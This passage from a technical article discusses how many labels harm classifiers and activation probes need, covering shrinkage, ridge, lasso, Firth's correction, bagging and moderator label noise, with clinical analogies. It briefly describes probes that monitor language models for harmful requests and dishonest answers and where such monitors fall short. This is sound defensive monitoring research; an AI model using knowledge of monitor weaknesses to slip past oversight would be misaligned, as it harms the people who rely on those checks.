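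B/√N is the number of labels that takes a probe halfway from chance to its floor. Wu and Wei fitted this number separately for each model and got 8,200 for the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 240 for the largest, with 72 billion. The AUROC at that point is not very good, about 0.66 for the smallest model and 0.72 for the largest. But these probes use every layer of the language model, and the one on the largest model has 655,360 coefficients. With an R² of 0.2, the clinical formula would require 26 million labels.

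The simpler probe with 3,584 coefficients, which reads one layer at the last word fragment, got halfway with only 99 labels. Its error falls more gradually after that, and Wu and Wei's fitted curve gives it an AUROC of very roughly 0.78 with 500 labels. The number of coefficients still matters. With few labels, one-layer probes beat all-layer probes on the truth task at every model size, by up to 0.28 in AUROC with 32 labels. The all-layer probes overtook them only at 10,000 labels or more.

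The number of labels needed depends at least as much on the task as on the size of the model. The table shows how many labels the all-layer probe needed to reach an AUROC of 0.90.

| Task | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
| True or false statement | not reached | not reached | 2,900 |
| Does the content break this policy clause? | not reached | 220,000 | 88,000 |

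The last task is the closest to content moderation, and it is by far the hardest for the largest model. The policy task took 2,600 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,100 with the 72-billion-parameter model. A team with 500 labels for a similar task would fall well short of 0.90.

Results are better on public safety datasets. Wu and Wei tested the all-layer probe, which has about 100,000 coefficients on the 7-billion-parameter model, on 14 of them. On seven, 32 labels were enough for an AUROC of at least 0.90. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on the same 14 datasets, so vocabulary alone often predicts the label. A team that tests its probe on such a dataset may underestimate how many labels it needs when harmful and harmless posts use the same words.

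Wu and Wei trained each probe with three seeds. The seed determines which training examples the probe gets, so differences between seeds reflect differences between samples. For harmful requests, the median standard deviation between seeds was only 0.0003 in AUROC, but that median covers everything from 32 labels to a million, so the spread at a few hundred labels could be much larger. Results on the truth task look less steady. When Wu and Wei resampled the seeds and refitted the curve, the 90% interval for B ran from 3,053 to 3,879, compared with 111 to 113 for harmful requests.

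### Ranking well with few labels

Wu and Wei fitted the simpler probe with a penalty on large coefficients, so it has a finite solution even when the sample is separated. For each seed, they chose the penalty strength from eight values ranging from 0.0001 to 1,000 and, for most models, the layer from five options. The clinical formula assumes no penalty. It also treats all 3,584 coefficients as equally free to vary, whereas a penalised probe makes little use of directions in which the activations hardly differ between texts. If the activations effectively vary in about 100 directions, 100 is a more realistic value for p. But the formula would still require about 4,000 labels at an R² of 0.2, so this explains only part of the gap.

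The rest of the explanation is that a probe can rank texts well despite large errors in its coefficients. Suppose the best possible probe has an AUROC of 0.95, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for harmful and harmless texts. The centres of the curves are then 2.33 standard deviations apart. For a probe trained on a small sample, the distance is 2.33 times the correlation between its scores and the best probe's scores within each class. A correlation of 0.8 gives a distance of 1.86 and an AUROC of 0.91, and a correlation of only 0.5 still gives an AUROC of 0.79.

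Two teams could therefore both get an AUROC of 0.91 from probes that disagree a good deal. If each probe's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the best probe's and the two probes' errors are unrelated, the correlation between the teams' scores within each class is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the teams also chose different layers, their coefficients cannot be compared.

AUROC also doesn't measure calibration. In the pre-eclampsia simulations with 75 women, unpenalised regression and ridge regression (one kind of penalised regression) both had an average AUROC of 0.68. But the unpenalised models had an average calibration slope of 0.45, meaning their predictions were much too extreme, while the ridge models had an average slope of 1.83, meaning theirs were much too cautious.

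So Wu and Wei's results and the clinical formula don't contradict each other. A few hundred labels may be enough for a probe that only has to rank posts for review. A platform that wants to remove every post with a predicted probability above 90% also has to check the probabilities. It can't use the heuristic factor for this, because the formula assumes an unpenalised fit, but it could set aside some labels for Platt scaling.

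### Where the clinical method does apply

Uniform shrinkage is realistic when a team has a few features and several hundred labels. One such design is the regression on half a dozen toxicity scores described earlier. Another is a regression whose features are a language model's answers to a rubric of eight or ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it names a target or contains a threat.

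For ten features, the formula's 398 labels are a sensible starting point if an R² of 0.2 is realistic. A more cautious convention is to assume 15% of the maximum R², which gave Martin and colleagues a minimum of 749 with balanced classes and ten predictors. The formula gives a smaller minimum for fewer features, but the team should collect more than that because slopes vary more in such small samples. In Pavlou, Omar and Ambler's simulations with 4 predictors, giving a model an 80% chance of an acceptable slope took 2.7 times as many patients as bringing the median slope to 0.9.

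Even at the recommended sample size, shrinkage often fails to bring the slope close to 1. In the pre-eclampsia simulations, the formula gave a sample size of 456 women. At that size, heuristic shrinkage produced a slope between 0.9 and 1.1 in 46% of samples, compared with 11% for samples of 75.

A single rubric item can cause separation, even when the rubric has few items. If only seven posts in the sample contain a threat and moderators judged all seven harmful, the coefficient for threats has no finite estimate. If they judged one of the seven harmless, the model can be fitted to the original sample, but about 37% of bootstrap resamples leave that post out, and in nearly all of those the coefficient has no finite estimate. The team should check for such items before it trusts a bootstrap factor. It could merge a rare item with a related one or use a penalty.

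A team can also make a probe small enough for the clinical method by cutting its coefficients from 3,584 to 10. The team records the activations for many unlabelled posts, finds the ten directions in which they vary most (the first ten principal components), and fits an ordinary logistic regression to each labelled post's position along those directions. But those directions may reflect topic or length more than harm, and then the classifier will rank posts poorly however well the team calibrates it.

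The team must choose the components without looking at the labels. Suppose none of the 3,584 activations had any real connection with harm, and the team picked the 10 that best predicted 500 labels. If the activations were independent, those ten would produce an LR of about 108 by luck. If the team counted only those ten, the heuristic factor would be 1 − 10/108 = 0.91, which suggests that the model hardly needs shrinking, even though the right factor is 0.

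## Penalties and averaging that change the ranking

Shrinking every coefficient by the same factor cannot correct a classifier that gives too much weight to the wrong features. Penalised regression can, because it shrinks some coefficients more than others during fitting. It also gives finite coefficients to an activation probe with more coefficients than labels, which cannot be fitted the ordinary way and then shrunk. But someone has to choose the penalty's strength, and a small sample contains little information about that.

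### Ridge, lasso and Firth's correction

Ordinary logistic regression maximises the log-likelihood. The penalised versions maximise the log-likelihood plus or minus another term:

ridge: log-likelihood − (λ/2) × (b1² + … + bp²)

lasso: log-likelihood − λ × (|b1| + … + |bp|)

Firth's correction: log-likelihood + ½ × log(det I)

A larger λ means a stronger penalty, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary fit. Some papers leave out the ½ in the ridge penalty, which only changes the scale of λ. Ridge makes coefficients smaller but almost never exactly zero, while lasso sets some to zero and so drops those features.

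In Firth's correction, I is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the sample determines the coefficients. Each post adds information in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is its predicted probability, so the extra term is larger when fewer predictions are close to 0% or 100%. The correction has no λ to choose. In the earlier example, moderators judged all seven posts with a threat harmful, so the coefficient for threats had no finite estimate. If threats are the model's only feature, Firth's correction is equivalent to adding half a harmful and half a harmless post both to the posts with threats and to those without. The odds that a post with a threat is harmful then become 7.5 to 0.5, a probability of about 94%. But the correction doesn't work for a probe with 3,584 coefficients and 500 labels, because the determinant of I is then zero and has no logarithm.

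Ridge shrinks most where the data are least informative. Take any direction in the space of features, meaning any weighted combination of them, and let h be the information the sample contains about its coefficient. This is roughly the number of labels, times the average q(1 − q), times the variance of the features along that direction. Ridge then multiplies the ordinary coefficient by about

h / (h + λ)

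Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give the exact version for linear regression. Along each principal component of the activations, the ridge weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, the denominator is tiny for a component that hardly varies, so even a slight accidental covariance can produce a huge weight. Adding λ/n to the denominator prevents this.

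### Two toxicity scores that nearly agree

The two toxicity scores from the earlier example have a correlation of 0.95, and both are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The platform has 200 labelled posts, and q(1 − q) averages 0.2. The direction in which both scores rise together has a variance of 1.95, so h is 200 × 0.2 × 1.95 = 78. The direction in which one rises and the other falls has a variance of 0.05, so h is 2. With λ = 2, ridge keeps 97.5% of the coefficient along the shared direction but only 50% along the difference.

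Without a penalty, the standard error of the difference between the two weights is about 1, so two teams could easily get weights as far apart as those in the table below. The last two rows give the linear predictors of two posts, excluding intercepts.

| | Team A, no penalty | Team B, no penalty | Team A, ridge | Team B, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the two scores | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.225 and 0.725 | 0.725 and 1.225 |
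| Post with scores 2.0 and 1.6 | 3.80 | 3.40 | 3.61 | 3.41 |
| Post with scores 1.7 and 2.2 | 3.65 | 4.15 | 3.68 | 3.93 |

Without a penalty, Team A's model ranks the first post highest, while Team B's model gives the top rank to the second post. With ridge, both models put the second post on top. Uniform shrinkage would have kept each team's weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so the teams would still have disagreed.

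Ridge raises the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights from 0.60 to 0.88. It improves the ranking much less, because the correlation between the two models' outputs was already 0.987 and rises only to 0.997. Ridge affects the ranking more when a model has many poorly determined directions, since their errors add up.

Ridge can also halve a justified difference between the tools' weights, such as when one tool recognises a kind of abuse that the other misses. The penalty also depends on the features' units. A score measured from 0 to 100 needs a coefficient a hundredth the size of one measured from 0 to 1, so ridge would barely penalise it. Teams therefore standardise their features first. Firth's correction doesn't depend on the units.

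Lasso's penalty doesn't favour any particular split of weight between the two scores. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 have the same absolute sum and so the same penalty, whereas ridge's sum of squares is 4 for the uneven splits and 2 for the even one. *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models* reports that, as expected, lasso's choice of predictors in breast cancer data was more sensitive to resampling when predictors were correlated. Ridge kept every predictor in every resample, but it does so almost by definition.

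### Very strong penalties and class means

As λ grows, all the coefficients approach zero and every prediction approaches the overall share of harmful examples. The direction of the coefficients settles down, however. With n labels, a share π of them harmful, the coefficients become approximately

b = (n × π(1 − π) / λ) × (mean of harmful examples − mean of harmless examples)

A classifier with a very strong ridge penalty ranks texts by their position along the line from the average harmless text to the average harmful one. Researchers often build this class-mean probe directly from the two averages, without fitting. Its probabilities are useless without recalibration, but it can rank texts well.

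A class-mean probe ignores correlations between features. If ten activations reflect the same swear words, the probe counts those words ten times. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes a variant that corrects for this by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix. With thousands of activations and few labels, that inverse is very unstable. Ridge at a moderate λ is a compromise between the two probes.

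Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained penalised probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of 15 language models. With 100 varied examples per class, the fitted probe was little more than a class-mean probe. Its cosine similarity with the class-mean direction was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on where in the prompt it read the activations. With 2,000 per class, the similarity fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. Learning the weights was worthwhile with this larger sample, since at the end of the user's request the fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.806 on reworded requests, compared with 0.741 for the class means.

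For a fine-tuned language model, zero is the wrong target, because shrinking billions of parameters towards it would destroy what the model knows about language. The natural equivalent is a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights:

training loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared changes to the pretrained weights)

If the penalty does not apply to the new classification layer, a very large λ freezes all the other layers, leaving a probe, which is a linear classifier on fixed activations. There seems to be little evidence on whether such a penalty makes harm classifiers fine-tuned on different training samples agree more.

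### Results in clinical simulations

Van Calster and colleagues tested these penalties in the same simulations as uniform shrinkage, choosing λ for ridge and lasso by cross-validation. The table adds these methods to the earlier comparison for five real, uncorrelated predictors, using the same combined score (lower is better).

| Events per variable | Patients in training sample | No shrinkage | Ridge | Lasso | Firth |
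|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 1.25 | 2.23 | 4.05 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 2.91 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the two smallest samples, ridge and lasso did much worse than no shrinkage. The calibration slope exaggerates the problem, because it can be enormous for a model that gives every patient nearly the same risk. Such a model is useless, but it doesn't make confident mistakes. Where lasso dropped every predictor, the researchers set the slope to 10.

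Firth's correction was the only method that consistently made the slopes vary less from sample to sample, and the only one that consistently shrank more in the samples that needed more shrinkage. Ridge and lasso usually shrank less in those samples. One likely reason is that Firth's penalty grows as the predictions become more extreme, and extreme predictions are the main symptom of overfitting. But the correction is mild. It improved the average slope less than any other method and did not improve the AUROC.

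Ridge ranked patients best when the predictors were correlated, as expected from the two-score example. Lasso ranked patients worse than the ordinary model when the predictors were uncorrelated and all useful, because it sometimes dropped one.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Teams usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the labelled comments into ten parts, fit the model to nine of them with each candidate λ, and measure its error on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then refit the model to all the comments using the λ with the lowest total error.

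*To tune or not to tune* shows how badly this can fail, using two samples of 100 cases with a single yes-or-no feature. In both samples, 80 cases have the feature and 9 of those have the event. Among the other 20 cases, none has the event in Sample 1 and one does in Sample 2. The true risks are about 4.5% without the feature and 11.4% with it. The table gives each method's predictions for cases without and with the feature.

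| Method | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ chosen by cross-validation | 0% and 11% | 10% and 10% |
| Ridge, λ fixed in advance | 3% and 11% | 6% and 11% |
| Firth's correction | 2% and 11% | 7% and 11% |

Changing one outcome moved the chosen λ from the smallest available value to the largest. In Sample 1, any shrinkage makes the predictions for the 20 event-free cases slightly worse, so cross-validation selects almost none. In Sample 2, when the one exceptional case is the test case, the unpenalised model gives it a risk of exactly zero. This error is so large that cross-validation selects as much shrinkage as possible. Over 500 simulated samples, cross-validation chose the smallest available λ in 42% and the largest in 38%.

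The fixed penalty was λ = 2, which is equivalent to assuming beforehand a 95% probability that the feature multiplies or divides the odds by no more than 4. If the two moderation teams agree on λ in advance, their classifiers have one less way to differ, but the penalty may be too strong. Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, tried the same fixed penalty on samples of 100 with five predictors. It calibrated about as well as Firth's correction when the predictors were weak or moderate, but it shrank too much when they were strong.

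### Better ways to tune

A different random split of the same labels into ten parts can lead to a different λ. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* suggests repeating the cross-validation, say 50 times, and taking one percentile of the resulting λ values. In later simulations this helped only a little, since most of the variation comes from the sample and not from the split.

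Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024), in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, point to another problem. Tenfold cross-validation fits each trial model to only 90% of the data, and a smaller sample needs a stronger penalty, so the chosen λ tends to be too large. Their modified tuning works like this for a team with 450 labels:

1. Draw 500 comments from the 450, with replacement.
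2. Run ordinary tenfold cross-validation on the 500, so that each trial model is fitted to 450.
3. Repeat this 100 times and choose the λ with the lowest average error.
4. Fit the final model to the original 450 comments with that λ.

They tested the method with 12 predictors, 5 of them truly predictive, and a true AUROC of 0.7. With 900 patients, the recommended sample size, 46% of ordinary models had a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, compared with about 65% of ridge and lasso models with modified tuning. With 680 patients, these shares fell to 35% for ordinary models and 53% for the penalised ones.

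Uniform shrinkage with the bootstrap factor did equally well on this measure, so a platform that cares only about calibration gains nothing from ridge. Unlike uniform shrinkage, though, ridge can change the ranking. With 680 patients, ridge with modified tuning had a higher AUROC than the ordinary model in 99% of samples, although the gains were small. In records of heart valve patients, ridge with the usual tuning, which shrinks more, ranked patients slightly better than the modified version. The best penalty for ranking may therefore be stronger than the best one for calibration.

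Modified tuning is unsuitable for most activation probes. Pavlou and colleagues advise against it when the classes are separated, because it shrinks less than ordinary tuning. It also draws comments with replacement, so about 63% of the comments in each test part will also be in the part used for fitting. When coefficients outnumber labels, a probe that can fit every training label would classify all of those comments correctly, so the test would understate the harm from overfitting.

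Another remedy is to use more than one penalty. Van de Wiel and colleagues divided a study of 21,570 people into small samples and predicted blood pressure from 17 variables, 5 of which were pure noise. Ordinary ridge used one λ for all 17 variables. A two-penalty model used one λ for age, sex and body mass index, which earlier research had linked to blood pressure, and another for the rest. With 100 people per sample, the two-penalty model reduced the average squared error by 16%. Ordinary ridge needed about 85 people, and unpenalised regression about 135, to match the accuracy of the two-penalty model with 50.

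A forum could do something similar by putting its toxicity scores in one group and weaker features, such as a comment's length or time of posting, in the other. A bad grouping does little harm, since the method did about as well as ordinary ridge when the researchers assigned variables to the two groups at random.

Giving each coefficient its own penalty, with a prior distribution to keep the penalties reasonable, shrank strong predictors less. This improved calibration over ordinary ridge, but with 100 people the predictions were less accurate than ridge's. All these results come from models with a few meaningful features, whereas the 3,584 activations of a probe have no obvious groups.

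### What happens with probes

Cross-validation may give no guidance on the penalty strength λ when the training data are easy to classify. When Mishra and colleagues trained probes on 100 examples per class, every penalty strength reached a cross-validated AUROC of about 1, so they needed a rule for breaking ties. Their main rule chose the lowest log-loss, a measure of error in the probabilities, and then the weakest penalty. Taking the first of the tied values instead selected the strongest penalty, which turned the probe into a class-mean probe.

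They compared the resulting probes on reworded requests, with the threshold set so that the probes flagged as many harmless requests as the language model refused. The table gives the median share of harmful requests the probes caught.

| Where the probe reads the activations | Main rule | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's request | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| Just before the model's reply | 40.3% | 47.9% |

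For probes read just before the language model's reply, the rule for breaking ties between penalty strengths changed the catch rate by almost 8 percentage points. Two teams with identical labels could therefore end up with noticeably different classifiers if their software breaks ties differently. Choosing the stronger penalty isn't necessarily better, because Mishra and colleagues show that probes at this position mostly detect whether the model is about to refuse. Teams should agree on the rule beforehand, and a validation set with harder examples would produce fewer ties.

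Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the penalty of their linear probes at λ = 1 instead of tuning it, because they trained on as few as one positive example and holding any back for validation would be wasteful. The probes were trained to detect spam emails and dishonest answers by a language model. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same few positives and many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

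With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The benefit for spam did not clearly extend to text messages.

A class-mean probe shows why the gain fades. The sampling variance of the difference between the means is proportional to

1/(number of positives) + 1/(number of negatives)

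With five harmful and five harmless posts, this is 0.4, and increasing the harmless posts to 1,750 reduces it to 0.2. Extra harmless posts can thus remove about half of this variance, and the rest depends on which few harmful posts the team happened to find. With 100 of each, it is only 0.02, so there is little left to gain. Tyagi and Heimersheim averaged over ten random seeds but did not report how often two of their probes disagreed about the same text.

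Emneby and colleagues used linear regression without a penalty to predict people's birth years from 4,096 activations of the language model Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 names. In about 97% of the principal components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero, so most of it could have been sampling noise. The probe nevertheless put much of its weight on components that hardly varied. With a fifth of the names held out, its squared error was 0.05 on the names used for fitting and 0.38 on the rest. A ridge probe's errors were 0.27 and 0.28.

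They also copied the part of the activations along each probe's direction from one person to another, to see whether the model's answer would change to match. Copying along the unpenalised probe's direction had no effect, while copying along the ridge direction roughly halved the error in the decade the model gave.

Weights that come from sampling noise change from sample to sample, so this is indirect evidence that ridge makes probes more stable. Noise is only part of the explanation, because the unpenalised probe also relied on directions that the network did not use in a small artificial network where the training data included every possible input. The study covers only numerical targets. Harm probes are usually logistic regressions, but ridge acts on them in much the same way.

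### Averaging over resamples

Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating) can also make a classifier steadier and, like a penalty, can change how it ranks comments. The team draws 200 resamples of its labelled comments, fits a model to each, and averages their predictions.

Bagging helps most when small changes in the data produce large changes in the model. With the two toxicity scores, lasso might pick the first score in half of the resamples and the second in the other half. The average then gives weight to both, much as ridge does. With a fixed λ, ridge coefficients change smoothly as the data change, so the average over resamples tends to be close to the original model and bagging adds little.

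All the resamples come from the same labelled comments, which limits what averaging can do. If a team's sample contains no friendly insults, none of its 200 resamples will either, and all 200 models will give insults too much weight.

The average of 200 models is also harder to explain than one model. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, try to get the stability of bagging in a single neural network. They first train 200 networks on resamples, then train a final network with a penalty for disagreeing with them:

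training loss + λ × average of |log(resample model's probability) − log(final model's probability)|

The average covers all training cases and many of the resample models. Because the penalty uses logarithms, a disagreement between 1% and 2% is penalised about six times as heavily as one between 85% and 95%. The penalty is therefore weakest at high probabilities, where a platform that removes posts above 90% most needs the models to agree.

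To measure stability, they took the median of the 200 networks' predictions for each test patient and calculated how far the final network's prediction was from it, on average.

| Data | Standard network | Network with stability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 4.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Heart attack patients | 5.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Framingham heart study | 8.8 points | 5.7 points |
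| Seriously ill hospital patients | 9.2 points | 7.1 points |

The AUROCs hardly changed, so the extra stability did not make the ranking worse. Bagging's predictions were even closer to the median than the penalised network's, as expected, because the mean of 200 predictions is usually near their median.

The same objection applies to the penalty. It pulls the final network towards the resample models, and the measure is the network's distance from those same models. Suppose Team A's resample models have a median prediction of 40% for some comment and Team B's have a median of 20%. The penalty might move Team A's prediction from 46% to 41% and Team B's from 26% to 21%. Each prediction is then 1 point from its own team's median instead of 6, but the two predictions are still 20 points apart.

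For 87% of the heart attack patients, the standard network's prediction was further from the median than at least 95% of the resample networks' predictions. In the simulated data this happened for only 6%, about what chance would produce. The standard network for heart attack patients therefore probably differed systematically from the resample networks, for example in how long it trained, and part of the improvement from 5.9 to 1.9 points may come from removing that difference.

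Averaging probably makes neural networks trained on fresh samples agree more, because it removes the variation that comes from random starting values. To measure by how much, a researcher could draw dozens of separate samples of 500 patients from the heart attack data, which come from the same large trial that Riley and Collins used. The researcher could then train a standard, a penalised and a bagged model on each sample and compare their decisions at a matched flag rate.

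## When labels are wrong or disputed

Shrinkage, penalties and averaging can all bring a classifier closer to the one that would result from training on many more labels from the same moderators. If those moderators often make mistakes, their labels don't reliably measure the intended target, and the classifier trained on the larger sample would be faulty too.

### Mistakes and disagreements

Some labelling mistakes are random. For example, a tired moderator might click the wrong button, which is equally likely for any harmless comment.

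Other mistakes depend on the content. A moderator who doesn't know a dialect may read a friendly greeting as a threat, take a reclaimed slur for an attack, or miss the malice in a sarcastic compliment. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) formalises this distinction by calling noise symmetric if every example has the same error rate, asymmetric if the rate depends only on the true class, and instance-dependent if it varies from example to example.

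Raters can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. Two people may interpret a joke about a religion the same way and still differ on whether it is abusive, because the policy doesn't settle the question. In such cases there is no right answer until the platform decides whose judgement counts. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that crowd workers' demographics measurably influenced how they applied five harmful-content labels to posts about US elections.

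This kind of disagreement can make two teams' classifiers differ no matter how many comments the teams label. Suppose 60% of one team's raters would call the joke abusive, but only 30% of the other team's raters would. Each classifier could be perfectly calibrated to its own raters, and the two would still score the joke differently. The bootstrap misses this source of instability because it resamples comments but keeps the same raters.

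### How often labels are wrong

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments that crowd workers had labelled for hostility to immigrants. Without seeing the crowd's labels, the expert agreed with the majority on 88% of the comments overall, 96% where the crowd had been unanimous and 72% where it had split. Split votes are therefore useful for finding doubtful labels, but they don't show whether the crowd made a mistake or the comment could be read both ways.

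Labels conflict more often on harder material. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected new human labels for 1,275 requests to chatbots from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. They chose requests that a set of classifiers had rated between 35% and 65% likely to be harmful. The new labels contradicted the originals for 28% of these requests. The new annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often, with a kappa of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The error rate over the whole dataset is probably much lower, since the sample excluded easy requests.

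*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a model's predictions differed from 597 of the 1,922 test labels in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Two researchers reviewed these 597 labels and found 335 of them problematic, which is 17% of the test set. They did not review the labels that matched the model's predictions, so they may have missed other problematic ones. But they knew that every label they were checking differed from the model's prediction, which may have made them more likely to judge a label problematic.

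Even a modest rate of rater error matters when toxic comments are rare. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million news comments, of which a majority of crowd raters judged 7.6% toxic. When most of a comment's other raters judged it non-toxic, a single rater still called it toxic 6% to 10% of the time, depending on how often the comment used words like "you". One rater's false alarms would therefore be almost as numerous as the toxic comments.

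Clinical outcomes can also be recorded wrongly, since a diagnostic test may miss a disease or a doctor may enter the wrong code. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* reports that, in Dutch records, changing the definition of a first cardiovascular event could substantially change a model's calibration while its ranking of patients stayed about the same. Moderation differs from medicine mainly in that such errors are more common and more often cannot be resolved by a later test.

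### Random mistakes flatten the probabilities

Let a be the chance that a moderator marks a truly harmless comment as harmful, and b the chance that a moderator marks a truly harmful one as harmless. If the mistakes are random, then for comments with any given features

P(recorded harmful) = a + (1 − a − b) × P(truly harmful)

Suppose a and b are both 0.1, and 99% of comments with certain features are truly harmful. Moderators will mark 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 89.2% of them as harmful. The linear predictor, or logit, falls from 4.6 to 2.1. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

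| True probability | Recorded probability | True logit | Recorded logit | Recorded ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.46 |
| 99.9% | 89.9% | 6.91 | 2.19 | 0.32 |

The recorded probability always stays between 10% and 90%, so random mistakes move extreme probabilities toward 50% far more than moderate ones. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves more generally that, when mistakes fall evenly on all the wrong classes, the probabilities of the recorded labels are on average closer to even than those of the correct labels. A model that matches the recorded probabilities is therefore not calibrated to the correct labels.

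When harm is rare, the rate at which labellers mark harmless posts as violations (a) matters far more than the rate at which they miss real violations (b). Suppose 1% of posts break a rule and both error rates are 10%. A team that labels 1,000 posts will find nine of the ten real violations and wrongly mark 99 harmless posts as violations.

### Shrinking a model that is already too cautious

Overfitting makes predictions too extreme and random label noise makes them not extreme enough, so the two errors partly cancel. Shrinkage removes the overfitting but not the effect of the noise.

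In the forum example, suppose 30% of reported comments are truly abusive and the true linear predictors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. With a = b = 0.1, a logistic regression fitted to a huge number of recorded labels would have coefficients about 0.68 times the true ones. If a sample of 200 exaggerates these by a factor of 1/0.83, the fitted coefficients are about 0.82 times the true ones. The calibration slope measured against the truth is then about 1.2, so the predictions are already too cautious.

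The forum can't see this because it has only the recorded labels. The slope against those labels is 0.83, so the forum multiplies the coefficients by 0.83. This raises the slope against the recorded labels to 1, but it also raises the slope against the true labels to about 1.5. The right factor was about 1.2, which would have enlarged the coefficients.

At a threshold of 90%, the forum would remove about 33 of every 10,000 reported comments using the true probabilities, about 13 using the unshrunken classifier trained on noisy labels, and about 1 using the shrunken one. These figures assume that both classifiers give the features the right relative weights. The shrunken classifier would look very stable at this threshold because it would remove almost nothing. A forum that flags a fixed share of comments would avoid the problem, because neither shrinkage nor this kind of flattening changes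 the order in which the true probabilities rank the comments.

Experiments outside moderation show the same reversal. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports on text classifiers trained with some labels deliberately corrupted. With clean labels, the classifiers' average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above their accuracy. It was 4.6 points below accuracy with 10% of labels wrong, 12.3 points below with 20%, and 24.3 points below with 40%. The researchers trained only one model at each noise level, but the trend is clear. They also applied temperature scaling using labels with the same errors, and they can't separate its effect from that of training.

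The usual measure of calibration error barely reflected the change, because it does not distinguish a model that is too confident from one that is too cautious. It was 7.0 points with clean labels and 6.4 points with 10% noise.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) studies recalibration alone, using photographs of animals and vehicles that several people had classified. Recalibrating a model to those people's votes reduced its calibration error against the votes but increased it against the reference labels. Recalibrating with an allowance for the voters' error rates had the opposite effects. A platform that tests a classifier with shrunken coefficients on more labels from the same moderators could therefore measure an improvement when the classifier has become worse.

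Multiplying every logit by the same factor can't undo the flattening, even if the forum knows the true labels. In the table, restoring a recorded probability of 58% to 60% takes a factor of 1.25, while restoring 89.2% to 99% takes 2.2. Using 1.25 for both leaves the second comment at 93%, and using 2.2 for both puts the first at 67%.

### Why random mistakes are the lesser problem

Random mistakes do not systematically favour any feature. If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the coefficients fitted to a very large sample of noisy labels stay in the right proportions, so the ranking stays right. In a small sample, though, the mistakes add variance to the coefficients. When a = b = 0.1, a recorded label for a borderline comment provides (1 − a − b)² = 64% as much information about the coefficients as a correct one. Two hundred labels with these error rates provide at most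 as much information as about 128 correct ones, and less if many comments are clear-cut.

Ridge can reduce this extra variance just as it reduces ordinary sampling error, and noisier labels need a stronger penalty. Uniform shrinkage also gets stronger when labels are noisier, but this makes matters worse because the noise has already flattened the predictions. In the earlier example with 10 features and an LR of 60, about 10 of the LR was due to chance and 50 was real. If random mistakes cut the real part to 64% of its size, the LR falls to 42 and the heuristic factor falls from 0.83 to 0.76, which shrinks the coefficients more.

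Labelling mistakes that depend on a comment's content change the relative weights. Suppose half of a forum's comments are in a dialect that its moderators don't know well, and 10% of comments are abusive both in the dialect and outside it. The moderators catch all the abuse, but they also wrongly flag 20% of the harmless dialect comments and 5% of the other harmless comments. They therefore mark 28% of the dialect comments and 14.5% of the others as abusive. In a large sample, a logistic regression trained on these labels with dialect as its only feature will give dialect a coefficient of 0.83 instead of the correct 0, which more than doubles the predicted odds of abuse.

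More data makes this error more consistent. The coefficient's standard error is about 0.23 with 500 labelled comments and about 0.07 with 5,000, so the teams agree more closely on the wrong value. Uniform shrinkage with a factor of 0.83 reduces the coefficient to 0.69. Ridge with λ = 2 keeps about 91% of the original coefficient in the smaller sample, because the labels support it strongly. A low flip rate between bootstrap models, or even between teams, is no evidence against such a bias if all the raters share it. Held-out labels from the same moderators don't reveal the bias either, because a classifier with the bias will predict them better than one without it.

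### What happened with the word "you"

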